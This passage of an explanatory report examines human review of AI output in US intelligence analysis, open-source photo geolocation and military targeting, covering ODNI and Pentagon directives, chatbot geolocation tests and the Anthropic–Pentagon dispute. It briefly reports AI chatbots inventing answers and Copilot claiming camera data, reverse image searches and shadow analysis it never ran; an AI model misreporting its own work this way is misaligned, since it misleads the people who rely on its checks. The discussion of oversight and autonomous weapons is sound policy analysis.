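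In January 2025, ODNI signed a newer directive specifically on AI, Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under it, intelligence staff remain accountable for analysis that draws on AI, and they must be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its findings when appropriate. Agencies must also tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless secrecy or security prevents it. The NGA's "human hands" notice is one such warning.

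Directive 505 lets analysts reject a finding, but it does not require anyone to examine every finding. Directive 203 indirectly creates that duty, because an analyst who uses an AI finding in a judgement must account for its quality. It is less clear what happens to output that goes straight to a reader. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reports that some AI-generated products reach senior policymakers with minimal human involvement.

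Most of Directive 505 also does not apply to unmodified AI tools that anyone can use for free on the same terms. The directive may therefore not require an analyst who uploads a public photograph to a free chatbot and asks where it comes from to tell recipients about the chatbot. Directive 203 still applies to the report, so the analyst would have to describe the method in it.

ODNI's six AI ethics principles are broader. MeriTalk lists them as respecting the law and acting with integrity; transparency and accountability; objectivity and equity; human-centred development and use; security and resilience; and grounding in science and technology. They supplement existing law and policy without overriding them. According to ODNI's page on the principles, its ethics framework guides staff who procure, build, use or manage AI.

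The intelligence community's website still listed the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* and the principles in July 2026. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the US Code, a federal statute requires the Director of National Intelligence's AI policies to follow ODNI's ethics guidance. Directive 505 also requires agencies to follow that guidance as part of their privacy and civil liberties safeguards. But the principles are general, and Directive 203 will give an analyst more practical help with a doubtful flag.

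In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also ordered the update of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, rescinded a 2024 memorandum on AI and its associated guidance. Directive 505 takes its minimum risk practices and impact assessments from those documents, but its rules on accountability and on rejecting AI findings do not depend on them. The new memorandum requires agencies to bring their policies into line with it, and it is unclear whether ODNI has rewritten Directive 505 since.

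In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, objected to the White House's national security memorandum on AI. The memorandum calls for testing and holds agency heads accountable for civil liberties. But it uses the phrase "human oversight" only once, in a complaint about America's competitors, and does not specify what an analyst must check.

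Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, expects AI to become an everyday "co-worker" for analysts within a few years, and has said that analysts are experimenting with ways to validate and cite its output, according to The Cipher Brief.

### What to do with 119 flags

In a hypothetical example, software scans 10,000 image tiles, 20 of which contain one launcher each. It finds 95% of the launchers and wrongly flags 1% of the other tiles.

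| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| No launcher | about 100 | about 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | about 119 | about 9,881 | 10,000 |

Only 19 of the 119 flags, or 16%, are correct. Both error rates are low, but launchers are so rare that a 1% false-alarm rate produces five times as many false flags as true ones. With the same detector, about 66% of flags would be correct if 200 tiles contained launchers, and about 2% if only two did.

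A flag that nobody has examined is "very unlikely" to be a launcher, in the terms Directive 203 uses for probability. An officer who has heard that the software finds 95% of launchers could easily assume that such a flag is very likely to be one.

For each flag, the analyst should:

1. Open the tile at full resolution and check when and where the satellite took it.
2. Compare it with earlier images of the same spot. An object that has not moved for a year may be a wreck or a storage tank.
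3. Consider what else it could be, and which visible feature would tell the two apart.
4. Look for evidence that does not come from the image, such as an intercepted message.
5. Write the judgement, with its likelihood, the reasons for the level of confidence and the software's part in it.

The first two steps would take one person about six hours, at three minutes each. They should eliminate many false alarms, leaving more time for the rest.

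If the analyst recognises 90% of the real launchers among the flags and mistakenly accepts 10% of the false alarms, about 17 launchers and 10 false alarms remain. A flag that has passed this check therefore has a 63% chance of being right, which is high enough to justify "likely" but not a stronger term.

Now suppose that another team listens for a particular radio signal, which it would pick up near half of the real launchers and near only 2% of the false alarms. A site with both the accepted image and the signal has about a 98% chance of holding a launcher, or "almost certain". Only eight or nine of the original 20 launchers would get that far. The sites without the signal fall to a roughly even chance, so the analyst should lower the estimate for them instead of leaving it at "likely". (Whether anyone may attack a confirmed launcher is a separate decision.)

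The second step helps this much because errors in the radio signal and the image can have different causes. A canvas decoy that fools one image detector might also fool a second one.

The launcher that the detector missed has still not been found. An analyst who checked 200 random unflagged tiles would have only about a 2% chance of finding it, but over many scans, analysts can use such samples to estimate how often the detector misses something.

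### Confirming where a picture comes from

Reporters and military analysts often examine the same public videos. In an open-source investigation, which establishes facts from publicly available material, both may need to know where and when somebody filmed a convoy or an explosion. Working out the place from the picture is called geolocation, and it is much older than social media. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) mentions Frederick Cook, who claimed to have climbed Denali in 1906 and offered what he said was a photograph of the summit. The photograph showed a different mountain, which was part of the evidence against him.

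To check a video that supposedly shows a convoy in a particular town, an investigator first lists fixed features, such as a mosque with two minarets, a water tower, a bend in the road and a row of five houses. The investigator then looks for them in satellite images of the town and works out where the camera must have stood. From that point, the tower has to be on the same side of the minarets as in the video, and the road has to bend the same way. Five or six features in the same arrangement are hard to explain by chance, whereas a mosque near a road proves very little because thousands of towns have one.

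If the post names no town, the investigator has to narrow the search. Radu Casapu, the world champion of GeoGuessr, a game in which players locate street scenes, told Georgia Tech that he starts with roads and electricity poles, which often look the same throughout a country, then moves on to vegetation and architecture. DW's *Geolocation Tool SPOT* describes a free service that searches OpenStreetMap for combinations of features, such as a church within 100 metres of a building with at least ten storeys. The investigator still has to compare the candidate locations with the picture.

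Shadows can help establish when a video was filmed. The height of an object divided by the length of its shadow on level ground gives the tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon, so a six-metre lamp post with a six-metre shadow means the sun was at 45 degrees. At noon in Kyiv in late December, the sun reaches only about 16 degrees, and the same post would cast a shadow of about 21 metres. A video with the shorter shadow therefore cannot have been filmed in Kyiv in December. Shadows alone rarely identify a place, because at any moment the sun is at the same height everywhere along a circle on the Earth's surface.

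Satellite images can also narrow down when a video was filmed. If a warehouse appears in the video but is gone from satellite images by May, the video was filmed before May, and someone who posts it as new in August is mistaken or lying.

Most importantly, a colleague can repeat this method. A newspaper can print the video frame beside the satellite image and circle the matching features so that readers can check the match themselves. A military analyst can do the same in a classified report. Even a good match does not establish who was in the convoy.

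### What a language model's guess is worth

A language model that accepts images can suggest within seconds where a photo was taken. Eliot Higgins of the open-source investigative group Bellingcat compared this to replacing a hand whisk with an electric one (reposted in Willison, 2025). The job goes faster, but somebody still has to check the result.

Bellingcat has repeatedly tested how well AI chatbots can identify where a photo was taken. In 2023, Bing's chatbot and Google's Bard struggled. In June 2025, Bellingcat gave 25 of its own holiday photos to 20 models and compared the results with those from Google Lens, an image search tool. According to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025), a few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens and the rest did worse.

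Two months later Bellingcat repeated the test with 24 models and 20 of the photos. It left out the other five because it had published them, so the models might have had access to the answers. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, the Global Investigative Journalism Network's repost of Bellingcat's account, explains that an answer earned ten points for an accurate and specific place, such as a neighbourhood or a trail, and none if the model made no attempt. Google's AI Mode came first. GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the older OpenAI model that had won in June. Most of the models made something up at least once.

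Twenty holiday photos are a small sample, and companies have since released many newer models. But investigators still risk losing access to a model they have relied on. OpenAI had withdrawn o4-mini-high by the time of Bellingcat's second test, so an investigator who had used it could no longer repeat the query. Investigators can still check a match between a photo and a satellite image after the model is withdrawn.

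Newer tests suggest that the best models have become very good at naming the country where a photo was taken but are weaker at giving reasons. Talreja and colleagues tested models on 500 street scenes from GeoGuessr. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country in 91% of them and GPT-5 in 88%, compared with 90 to 97% for three expert players. The researchers also compared the models' reasons with the experts', using a score from 0 to 100 that rises with matching points and falls with missing or unmatched ones. The experts averaged about 57 when compared with one another, while GPT-4.1, the best model on this measure, scored 44.

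As a baseline, the researchers also gave a language model the correct location without the picture and had it make up reasons for that answer. The made-up reasons scored 18. Some small open models that had seen the pictures scored only 22 to 24.

Another language model did the scoring, and its scores for individual answers differed from human graders' by about 12 points on average, so the exact gap between experts and models should be treated with some caution. A model could also lose points for giving a sound reason that the expert had not thought of. This measure is still the more relevant one for a reviewer, because an editor can check a clue such as "the roadside posts have black caps" against the picture, while "This is Austria" gives them nothing to check.

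A location has to be more precise than a country to support a news story or an intelligence report. *GeoContext* (2026) tested five models in September 2026 and counted an answer as correct if it was within a kilometre and more specific than a city. Claude Opus 5 was correct in 53% of its answers and Gemini Flash in 51%, while the other three models scored between 25% and 33%.

The models in this test also received a reference point at some distance from the true location. The two most accurate models named that point as their answer in 12% and 19% of cases, and one small model did so in 42%. The claimed location in a social media post is the same kind of hint, so an investigator should ask the model about the picture without the caption, then compare the answer with the claim.

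Accuracy also varies by region. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) tested ten models and found that they were more accurate in places like North America and Western Europe than in underrepresented areas. A model's high average accuracy may therefore not hold for a video from rural Sudan.

A model's guess at a photo's location is still useful as a lead. In *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025), Foeke Postma, who ran Bellingcat's 2025 tests, says that models help him interpret details he might not immediately catch. In CJR's test, most of the chatbots found the exact location of a Los Angeles protest photo by reading out-of-focus signs. If a model narrows the search from a continent to three towns, the investigator can then check satellite images of those towns.

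A test published by the Columbia Journalism Review shows why investigators need to verify a chatbot's guess about a photograph's origin. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten news photographs and asked whether each was real, where and when it was taken, and who took it. Only 14 of the 280 queries produced an answer with the correct place, date and photographer. For a picture of the 2024 floods in Valencia, one of Grok's modes gave too much weight to a "Venice Beach" T-shirt and placed the floods in Venice. The photographs had been widely published and a reverse image search could find them quickly, so the test measured the chatbots on a task for which a better tool exists. The test also dates from 2025, so its results may not apply to newer models.

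### A caveat that disappears

An AI summary can mislead even when every word in it appears in the source. For example, an informant's report might read, "A fisherman with a poor record of accuracy heard from his cousin that two launchers reached the harbour on Tuesday," and the AI summary might read, "Two launchers reached the harbour on Tuesday." An analyst who checks the place and the day will find no mistake, but the summary presents hearsay from an unreliable source as fact.

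The same thing can happen in a newsroom when "police believe" becomes a plain statement.

Directive 203 is a good defence if analysts apply it to the original report rather than the summary, because they cannot describe the fisherman's reliability without knowing that he exists. The citation should lead to the informant's report, and an analyst should open that report whenever an important judgement depends on it. Software designers could also keep the description of the source in a separate field that the summarising tool cannot rewrite. The analyst could still ignore the field, but the words "poor record" would at least be on the screen.

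### A translation that nobody on shift can read

The US National Security Agency uses software to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages, which lets analysts sort through millions of intercepted communications, according to The Cipher Brief. No night shift has fluent speakers of all these languages, so analysts sometimes rely on translations from languages they do not know. Like a newsroom editor in the same position, they can check the names and numbers but not the tone.

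Software might translate part of an intercepted call as "the wedding is on Thursday". The speaker may mean an actual wedding, "wedding" may be the group's usual word for an attack, or the translation may not show that the speaker was joking. Someone who knows the language and the speakers has a chance of telling which it is.

If Thursday is four days away, the analyst can wait until morning for a linguist to check the translation. If the caller said "tonight", people could die because of the delay, and Directive 203's standards also include timeliness. The analyst should then send the warning at once, state that no linguist has checked the translation, give the original words and lower the confidence accordingly. A newspaper seldom has such a good reason to publish before checking.

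### Two tools, one source

A second report should raise an analyst's estimate only if it could have differed from the first. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that an explosion has damaged a port. A tool that monitors social media then reports an explosion there. If such a report is six times as likely when the port is damaged as when it is not, the chance rises to 60%. A second tool, which summarises news sites, reports the same explosion. If its report is independent and equally strong, the chance rises to 90%, or "very likely".

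But the news site may have copied the Telegram post that the first tool found. If so, the second report adds no evidence, and the correct figure is still 60%. The analyst sees differently worded summaries from two companies' tools and has no obvious reason to suspect a common origin.

Models can also make the same mistake independently. One of Bellingcat's photos showed a beach hotel and a Ferris wheel in the Dutch town of Noordwijk. Most of the older models got the country right, but many answered Scheveningen, another seaside town with a Ferris wheel. Scheveningen's wheel stands on a pier, while the one in the photo rises behind sand dunes. An investigator who relied on the most common answer might well have picked the wrong town. Comparing the wheel's position with a satellite image would have ruled out Scheveningen.

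AI tools sometimes cite separate verification methods that they never used. In CJR's test, Microsoft's Copilot attributed a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar to a John Smith at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. It cited camera data, three reverse image searches, a shadow-analysis tool and copyright records, and reported that they all agreed. It had run none of these checks, and the uploaded screenshot contained no camera data.

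An analyst or reporter therefore has to trace each AI output back to the original post, image or document, and repeat any check it cites, before counting two outputs as two sources. Directive 505 helps a little by requiring agencies to keep data traceable through their AI systems "to the maximum extent practicable". If both reports about the port lead to the same Telegram post, they count as one source, and the reporter should try to reach someone who can see the port.

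## Human judgement in military targeting

An analyst who is almost certain that a vehicle in a valley is a missile launcher has answered an intelligence question. Whether anyone may attack it also depends on who lives nearby, which weapons are available and what the attack would achieve. In the US armed forces, several people normally consider these points before a strike. AI software now helps with much of their work, so it may have settled many questions before the commander formally decides.

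### From a detection to a strike

US forces plan some strikes days or months ahead and carry out others against targets that appear without warning. The steps are roughly the same for both, but staff have to hurry through them when a launcher might drive away in 20 minutes.

Palantir's Maven Smart System covers several of these steps. Lyngaas describes a video that Palantir posted in March 2026, in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated how the software identifies potential targets and moves them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Staff used to do this in eight or nine separate systems, moving detections by hand. The video does not show how often the software is wrong or how long anyone looks at a target.

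The table shows each step of the process for the launcher. The last column lists what software can determine at each step, which will vary between units and operations.

| Step | What a person decides | What software may have settled by then |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | An analyst decides whether the vehicle is a launcher. | Which images the analyst opens |
| Nomination | Intelligence staff decide whether to propose it as a target. | Which detections are at the top of the list, and which reports appear beside them |
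| Legal review | A military lawyer advises whether an attack would be lawful. | The summary of the evidence in the file |
| Collateral-damage review | A specialist judges who and what else the attack might hit. | The estimated blast area and number of people nearby |
| Approval | A commander approves, delays or refuses the attack. | The suggested weapon and the order of the queue |
| Strike | A pilot or weapon crew checks that the scene still matches the order. | The route and aiming point |

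The published versions of the US military's collateral-damage method can be summarised as five questions. Has the target been positively identified? Are there civilians or protected buildings within range of the weapon's effects? Could another weapon or method do the job with less harm? If not, how many civilians is the strike expected to kill or injure? Is that excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a more senior commander need to decide? Software can help a lot with the second, third and fourth questions, but the first depends on the analyst's work and the last requires a judgement.

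Suppose the launcher is 60 metres from a farmhouse that an old database lists as abandoned. The software estimates that nobody will be hurt. The lawyer, the specialist and the commander all see that estimate and approve the strike. Their three approvals rest on a single database entry, much as two AI reports can rest on one Telegram post. A fourth reviewer would add nothing unless they looked at a recent image of the farmhouse.

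The order in which target nominations reach the commander also matters. If software ranks 60 nominations and the commander has time for only 20, the commander decides on the top 20 and the other 40 wait. Retired Air Force Lieutenant General David Deptula says in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain (the sequence from finding a target to striking it) and AI controlling it. In this example, the software supports the commander's decisions on individual nominations but also largely controls which nominations the commander considers.

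### What the law requires of the person who decides

The main rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, but accepts the principles of distinction and proportionality and a duty to take feasible precautions.

**Distinction** means that attackers may aim only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. In case of doubt, the protocol requires them to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that places such as homes and schools are not in military use. It sets no numerical threshold for doubt. In the earlier example, a flagged vehicle that had passed an analyst's check had a 63% chance of being a launcher. The commander has to decide whether that is enough, and the answer may differ between a lone vehicle in a desert and one in a village.

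Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct" military advantage the attacker anticipates. Suppose software predicts three civilian deaths. A commander might reasonably accept that risk to stop a launcher about to fire at a city, but not to destroy one that has been broken down for months. The software's prediction is the same in both cases, and the law provides no formula for weighing civilian deaths against military advantage.

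The principle of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

This last duty is the most relevant to reviewing AI output. Suppose opening the original image takes two minutes. It is hard to argue that this check was not feasible if the target is a barracks that has stood there for 30 years, but two minutes may be too long if a launcher is raising its missile.

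Commanders are responsible for decisions to use lethal force and for the consequences, but the law sets no explicit limits on where they can use AI in the kill chain, according to Lyngaas. No treaty specifies a minimum review time or a maximum error rate for target-detection software, or requires a person to look at every image.

A commander who relied on AI must usually show that relying on it was reasonable. A detector that found 95% of launchers in desert tests might find far fewer in a forest. Somebody on the staff has to know that the tests took place in a desert and say so, though the commander does not need to understand the software's code. Cory Simpson, a former legal adviser to US Special Operations Command, told Lyngaas that the need for legal experts will grow at every stage, from buying a weapon to firing it.

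### Appropriate judgement and meaningful control

US policy and international debate use different phrases for the human role. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires designers to build weapons with autonomous functions so that the people in charge can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The "appropriate" level of human judgement is not fixed. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper, which says the level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. It adds that human judgement means wider human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control.

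Suppose an officer sends a drone to search one square kilometre for 30 minutes and destroy any launcher of a certain model. Under the directive, a "specific target group" can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a particular model. The officer has therefore chosen only a class of target, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon. If the officer had picked out three launchers in a convoy and sent the drone to destroy them, it would be semi-autonomous.

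The autonomous drone could still comply with the directive without anyone approving the strike on each launcher. Unless an exception applies, senior officials would have to approve the drone before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. The Pentagon would have to test it under realistic conditions, train its operators and give it clear controls. The drone would also have to keep to the area and time the officer intended. If it couldn't, it would have to stop or ask for more instructions.

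The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. In 2026 a Pentagon official nevertheless told Lyngaas that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", which is true only if switching on the weapon counts as being in the loop.

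Many campaigners and some governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". The British campaign group Article 36, named after the protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons, brought it into the debate in 2013. The phrase has no agreed legal definition, but it generally means that people must understand a weapon and its surroundings well enough to foresee what it will do, and must be able to influence the result. Pressing a button without knowing what is on the screen would not be enough.

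In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people using it, so a drone should not attack a launcher if children walk up to it. Its actions must also be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

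Neither condition requires a person to approve every attack. Some campaigners do want that, so whether meaningful human control requires a human in the loop depends on whose version is used. The phrase can also demand more than a human in the loop:

| Situation | Human in the loop? | Meaningful human control? |
|---|---|---|
| An operator approves each target after three seconds, without seeing the evidence. | Yes | No |
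| An analyst and a commander examine one target for an hour and can refuse to attack it. | Yes | Yes |
| A captain turns on a ship's missile defences for ten minutes in an empty area of sea. | No | Probably |
| A commander sends drones into a city for a week to attack anyone who looks armed. | No | No |

DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop using the human-in-the-loop concept to assess AI, for the reason shown in the first row. He points out that the concept sets no minimum quality for human involvement and draws attention away from earlier decisions during design and testing. He proposes meaningful human control as the standard for AI in targeting, and argues that the Pentagon effectively applies it already, though in a disjointed way.

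Bloomberg's report on US targeting doctrine, carried by NDTV, instead describes the directive as falling far short of what campaigners for meaningful human control want. Both descriptions can be right, because the directive's rules on testing, training and limits on time and area would satisfy much of a standard like the philosophers', but not someone who thinks a person must choose each target.

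### Whether the directive covers Maven

The Department of Defense directive applies to weapons and expressly excludes unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities, and autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A decision-support system that suggests targets to staff therefore seems to fall outside it.

The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that use autonomy to identify potential targets, point them out to operators or decide which selected targets to attack first. A program that detects launchers would be covered if it ran inside a missile, but probably not if it ran on an analyst's computer, even if a commander ordered a strike based on its output an hour later.

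*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes treating a software-run kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the most influential software under the directive's rules on testing and training, but it could also cover many maps, databases and messaging tools that happen to be connected to the chain. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates or ranks targets, or estimates harm to civilians.

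The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethics principles cover Maven because they apply to AI whether or not it is part of a weapon. Under these principles, staff must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they use AI. In 2021 the Pentagon added a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, which stress oversight, verification and monitoring.

The Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, including tools that identify targets or process surveillance, about these tenets. KJZZ reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets are in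 a memo and not a department instruction. The division that helps staff apply them had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

### The June 2026 memorandum

The White House has published the full text of the memorandum that ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. Donald Trump signed it on 5 June 2026, so the update was due by 3 September. As of early December, the 2023 version still seems to be the latest one available to the public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or may not have released the new text.

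The White House memorandum does not specify how much human judgement the new directive should require. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Human-on-the-loop oversight could meet that definition, because a person can monitor and correct a system without approving each action in advance.

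The memorandum requires the Pentagon to review the directive every year. It also provides for a classified annex, so the public text is not the whole policy.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update, asking how the Pentagon would reduce them if a new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, and Congress must also be told about waivers. Lawmakers would therefore learn of a weaker rule, but they would have to pass a law to block it.

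The Pentagon is preparing to use many more autonomous weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials want the new command to start operating by 1 October 2027. The mission description quoted there includes building cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers. A large force of drones would make it harder for a person to approve every strike, particularly if the enemy jams the link to the operator.

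### What the new targeting doctrine foresees

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, which sets out how the US armed forces choose what to attack. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it, so outsiders depend on Bloomberg's account, published by NDTV.

A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current "'human in the loop' systems, in which a human initiates actions" with future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

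A Pentagon official, asked about the doctrine, told Bloomberg that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets.

These statements do not directly contradict each other, because the official described the present and the chapter describes the future. Still, "always" is a strong word for a practice that the department expects to change, according to its own doctrine. "Critical" is also open to interpretation. Approving a strike is surely critical, but it is less clear whether choosing which 20 of 60 nominations a commander sees is too.

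The doctrine also uses "in the loop" slightly differently from usual. It applies the term when a human starts the action, whereas the term usually means that a human must approve the action before it takes effect. If software detects a launcher, opens a file, suggests a missile and then waits for a commander's approval, AI has initiated the process, but the commander is still in the loop for the strike. The phrase "with human monitoring" suggests that the doctrine means something more automatic than this, though the published quotations are not conclusive.

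Other passages are more cautious. The doctrine tells forces to avoid relying too much on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but does not provide them.

According to the doctrine, AI may quickly compare data from several platforms to corroborate information about a target. This looks too optimistic because, as with the two reports about the port, agreement means little if the platforms all drew on the same source.

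### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic publicly fought over who sets the limits on military use of AI. On 9 January, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic, whose model Claude was running on the Pentagon's classified networks, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against its use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance within the United States. The Pentagon then took what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company in February and March.

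According to NDTV, Anthropic insisted that its technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that humans should make the final decision to use force. The objection to letting a machine make that decision would remain even if better models overcame the reliability problem.

The Pentagon holds that the law and the chain of command should decide how the military uses its tools. Its officials say that the military obeys the law and that humans make the lethal decisions. The White House later added in a memorandum that no company should be able to stop the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, or disable or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

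There is a good case for that last demand. People could die if a model refused a task in the middle of an operation because its maker had changed a setting, and the company's executives are unelected. But a supplier can refuse to sell a product for a certain purpose without keeping the ability to shut it off. A contract could rule out autonomous weapons from the start and forbid the company from interfering with any agreed use.

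The "any lawful use" rule is a weaker limit than it sounds because the law has few explicit rules about AI. Anthropic's refusal would restrict the Pentagon very little if Pentagon officials are right that AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The Pentagon would mostly give up future options, which are the focus of the new doctrine.

Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons would not prevent many of the problems with targeting software. Sources told Lyngaas that Claude and other AI tools had helped flag potential targets in Iran. If a commander approved such a target after a ten-second look, a human would still have made the final decision, so the use would stay within the limit.

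Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, interprets the June memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum's wording is somewhat narrower, covering companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, and agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year. A company that openly negotiates one restriction might argue that it has not shown such a pattern.

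The two sides were still in what Lyngaas called a "messy legal battle" in May 2026. It is unclear whether the courts have since settled it.

### British, NATO and European rules

Britain uses language closer to that of the campaigners. *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI, opposes systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". Under this wording, involvement in design, testing and planning can count. The policy also accepts that a warship's defences may have to fire at incoming hypersonic weapons faster than a person can react. Britain therefore does not require a human in the loop for every attack either.

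This is more permissive than an older British view. DiNapoli quotes Air Chief Marshal Brian Burridge, who wrote in the early days of armed drones that the law expected the person "at the end of the delivery chain" to make the final assessment. A pilot looking at the farmhouse would meet that expectation, unlike an engineer who tested the software two years earlier.

NATO's six principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, are closer to the American rules. They call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Like the Pentagon's AI ethics principles, they apply to more than weapons, so they cover software like Maven. But they do not specify how long a commander should examine a target.

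| Rule set | Main wording | Requires a person to approve each attack? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate levels of human judgment | No |
| British policy, 2022 | Meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement | No |
| NATO principles | Appropriate judgment and care, with clear human responsibility | No |

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company sells the same image-detection software to an army and a mountain rescue service, the act can apply to the rescue service's use but not to the army's. The act may require a European newspaper to label an AI-written story about an air strike, but it places no duty on the forces that used AI to choose the target. Those forces still have to follow the law of war and their own national rules.

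### Is speed a choice?

The usual argument for reducing human involvement is that war is becoming too fast for it. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who was then responsible for North America's air defence, told senators that making decisions "at the speed of relevance" required the military to move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. DiNapoli notes that O'Shaughnessy still wanted people to make the decisions that raise ethical and moral questions. For a similar reason, Craig Martell doubted that every autonomous decision could have a human in the loop.

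The argument against requiring human review of each target is strongest for defence. A crew with 20 seconds before a missile hits their ship did not choose that deadline, and the ship could sink if an officer had to study each missile first. Directive 3000.09 allows for this by exempting supervised systems from its senior review if they protect crewed ships or bases from sudden attacks and target objects such as missiles, not people.

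Supporters also point to the weapons rivals are building. Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman told Task & Purpose that American adversaries were developing weapons that would fire automatically when they detected movement. He offered no evidence in the article, and it is not clear that other armies should copy a weapon that fires at anything that moves. But an army that takes an hour to make a decision its enemy makes in a minute may lose, and its own soldiers and civilians would suffer as a result.

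Gary Corn, the former Pentagon lawyer, took the opposite view, telling Lyngaas that the story is about "how fast you choose to — or can afford not to — run with scissors". On this view, commanders choose much of the speed themselves.

The campaign against Iran supports Corn to some extent. In a sworn declaration reported by Task & Purpose, Stanley stated that the US military had used AI to send more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours, an average of one target every 2.9 minutes. This average does not measure how long anyone spent on a target, since several teams can work at once and staff may have prepared many of the files months earlier. But Iran did not set the 96-hour pace. Spreading the same strikes over eight days would have doubled the time available for each, though it would also have given Iran four more days to move its launchers or fire them.

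The harm from that delay depends on the target. A mobile launcher may be gone in an hour, so waiting could mean losing it. A headquarters building will still be there next week, and the main loss from waiting may be surprise. If analysts treat both as equally urgent, they review the headquarters less well than they could have, and an old database can be most misleading about fixed buildings.

Faster software could also give people more time to review targets. If it finds the launcher in six minutes instead of six hours, staff can spend some of the time saved checking the farmhouse. The same tools could also give reviewers better evidence. Retired General Joseph Votel told Task & Purpose that his forces used to leave a lot of information unused because they had too few analysts. But retired General Michael Kurilla said that data analytics and AI let the US military greatly increase the number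 of strikes it could carry out. Commanders seem to have used at least part of the time saved to attack more targets.

A commander could base the length of each review on how long the decision can actually wait. A launcher that is raising its missile might get only a two-minute check by someone who already knows the area. If the launcher has been parked under a bridge for days, there is time to send a drone for another look and find out whether anyone lives in a nearby farmhouse.

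## Cases in which people approved and the error went through

A review is nominal, however long it takes, if the reviewer approves the work without an examination that could have revealed a given error. The same review can therefore be nominal for one kind of error and not for another. An editor who spends ten minutes on the style of an AI-written story has reviewed its grammar but has given its figures only nominal review.

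Four signs suggest that a review is nominal:

- The reviewer has no time. Opening the source would take longer than the whole review.
- The reviewer has no access to the evidence, and sees only a summary, a name or a set of coordinates.
- The reviewer lacks the skill to judge the evidence, like an editor approving a translation into a language they can't read.
- The reviewer has no real power to refuse, because a superior would overrule them or there is nothing else to fill the page.

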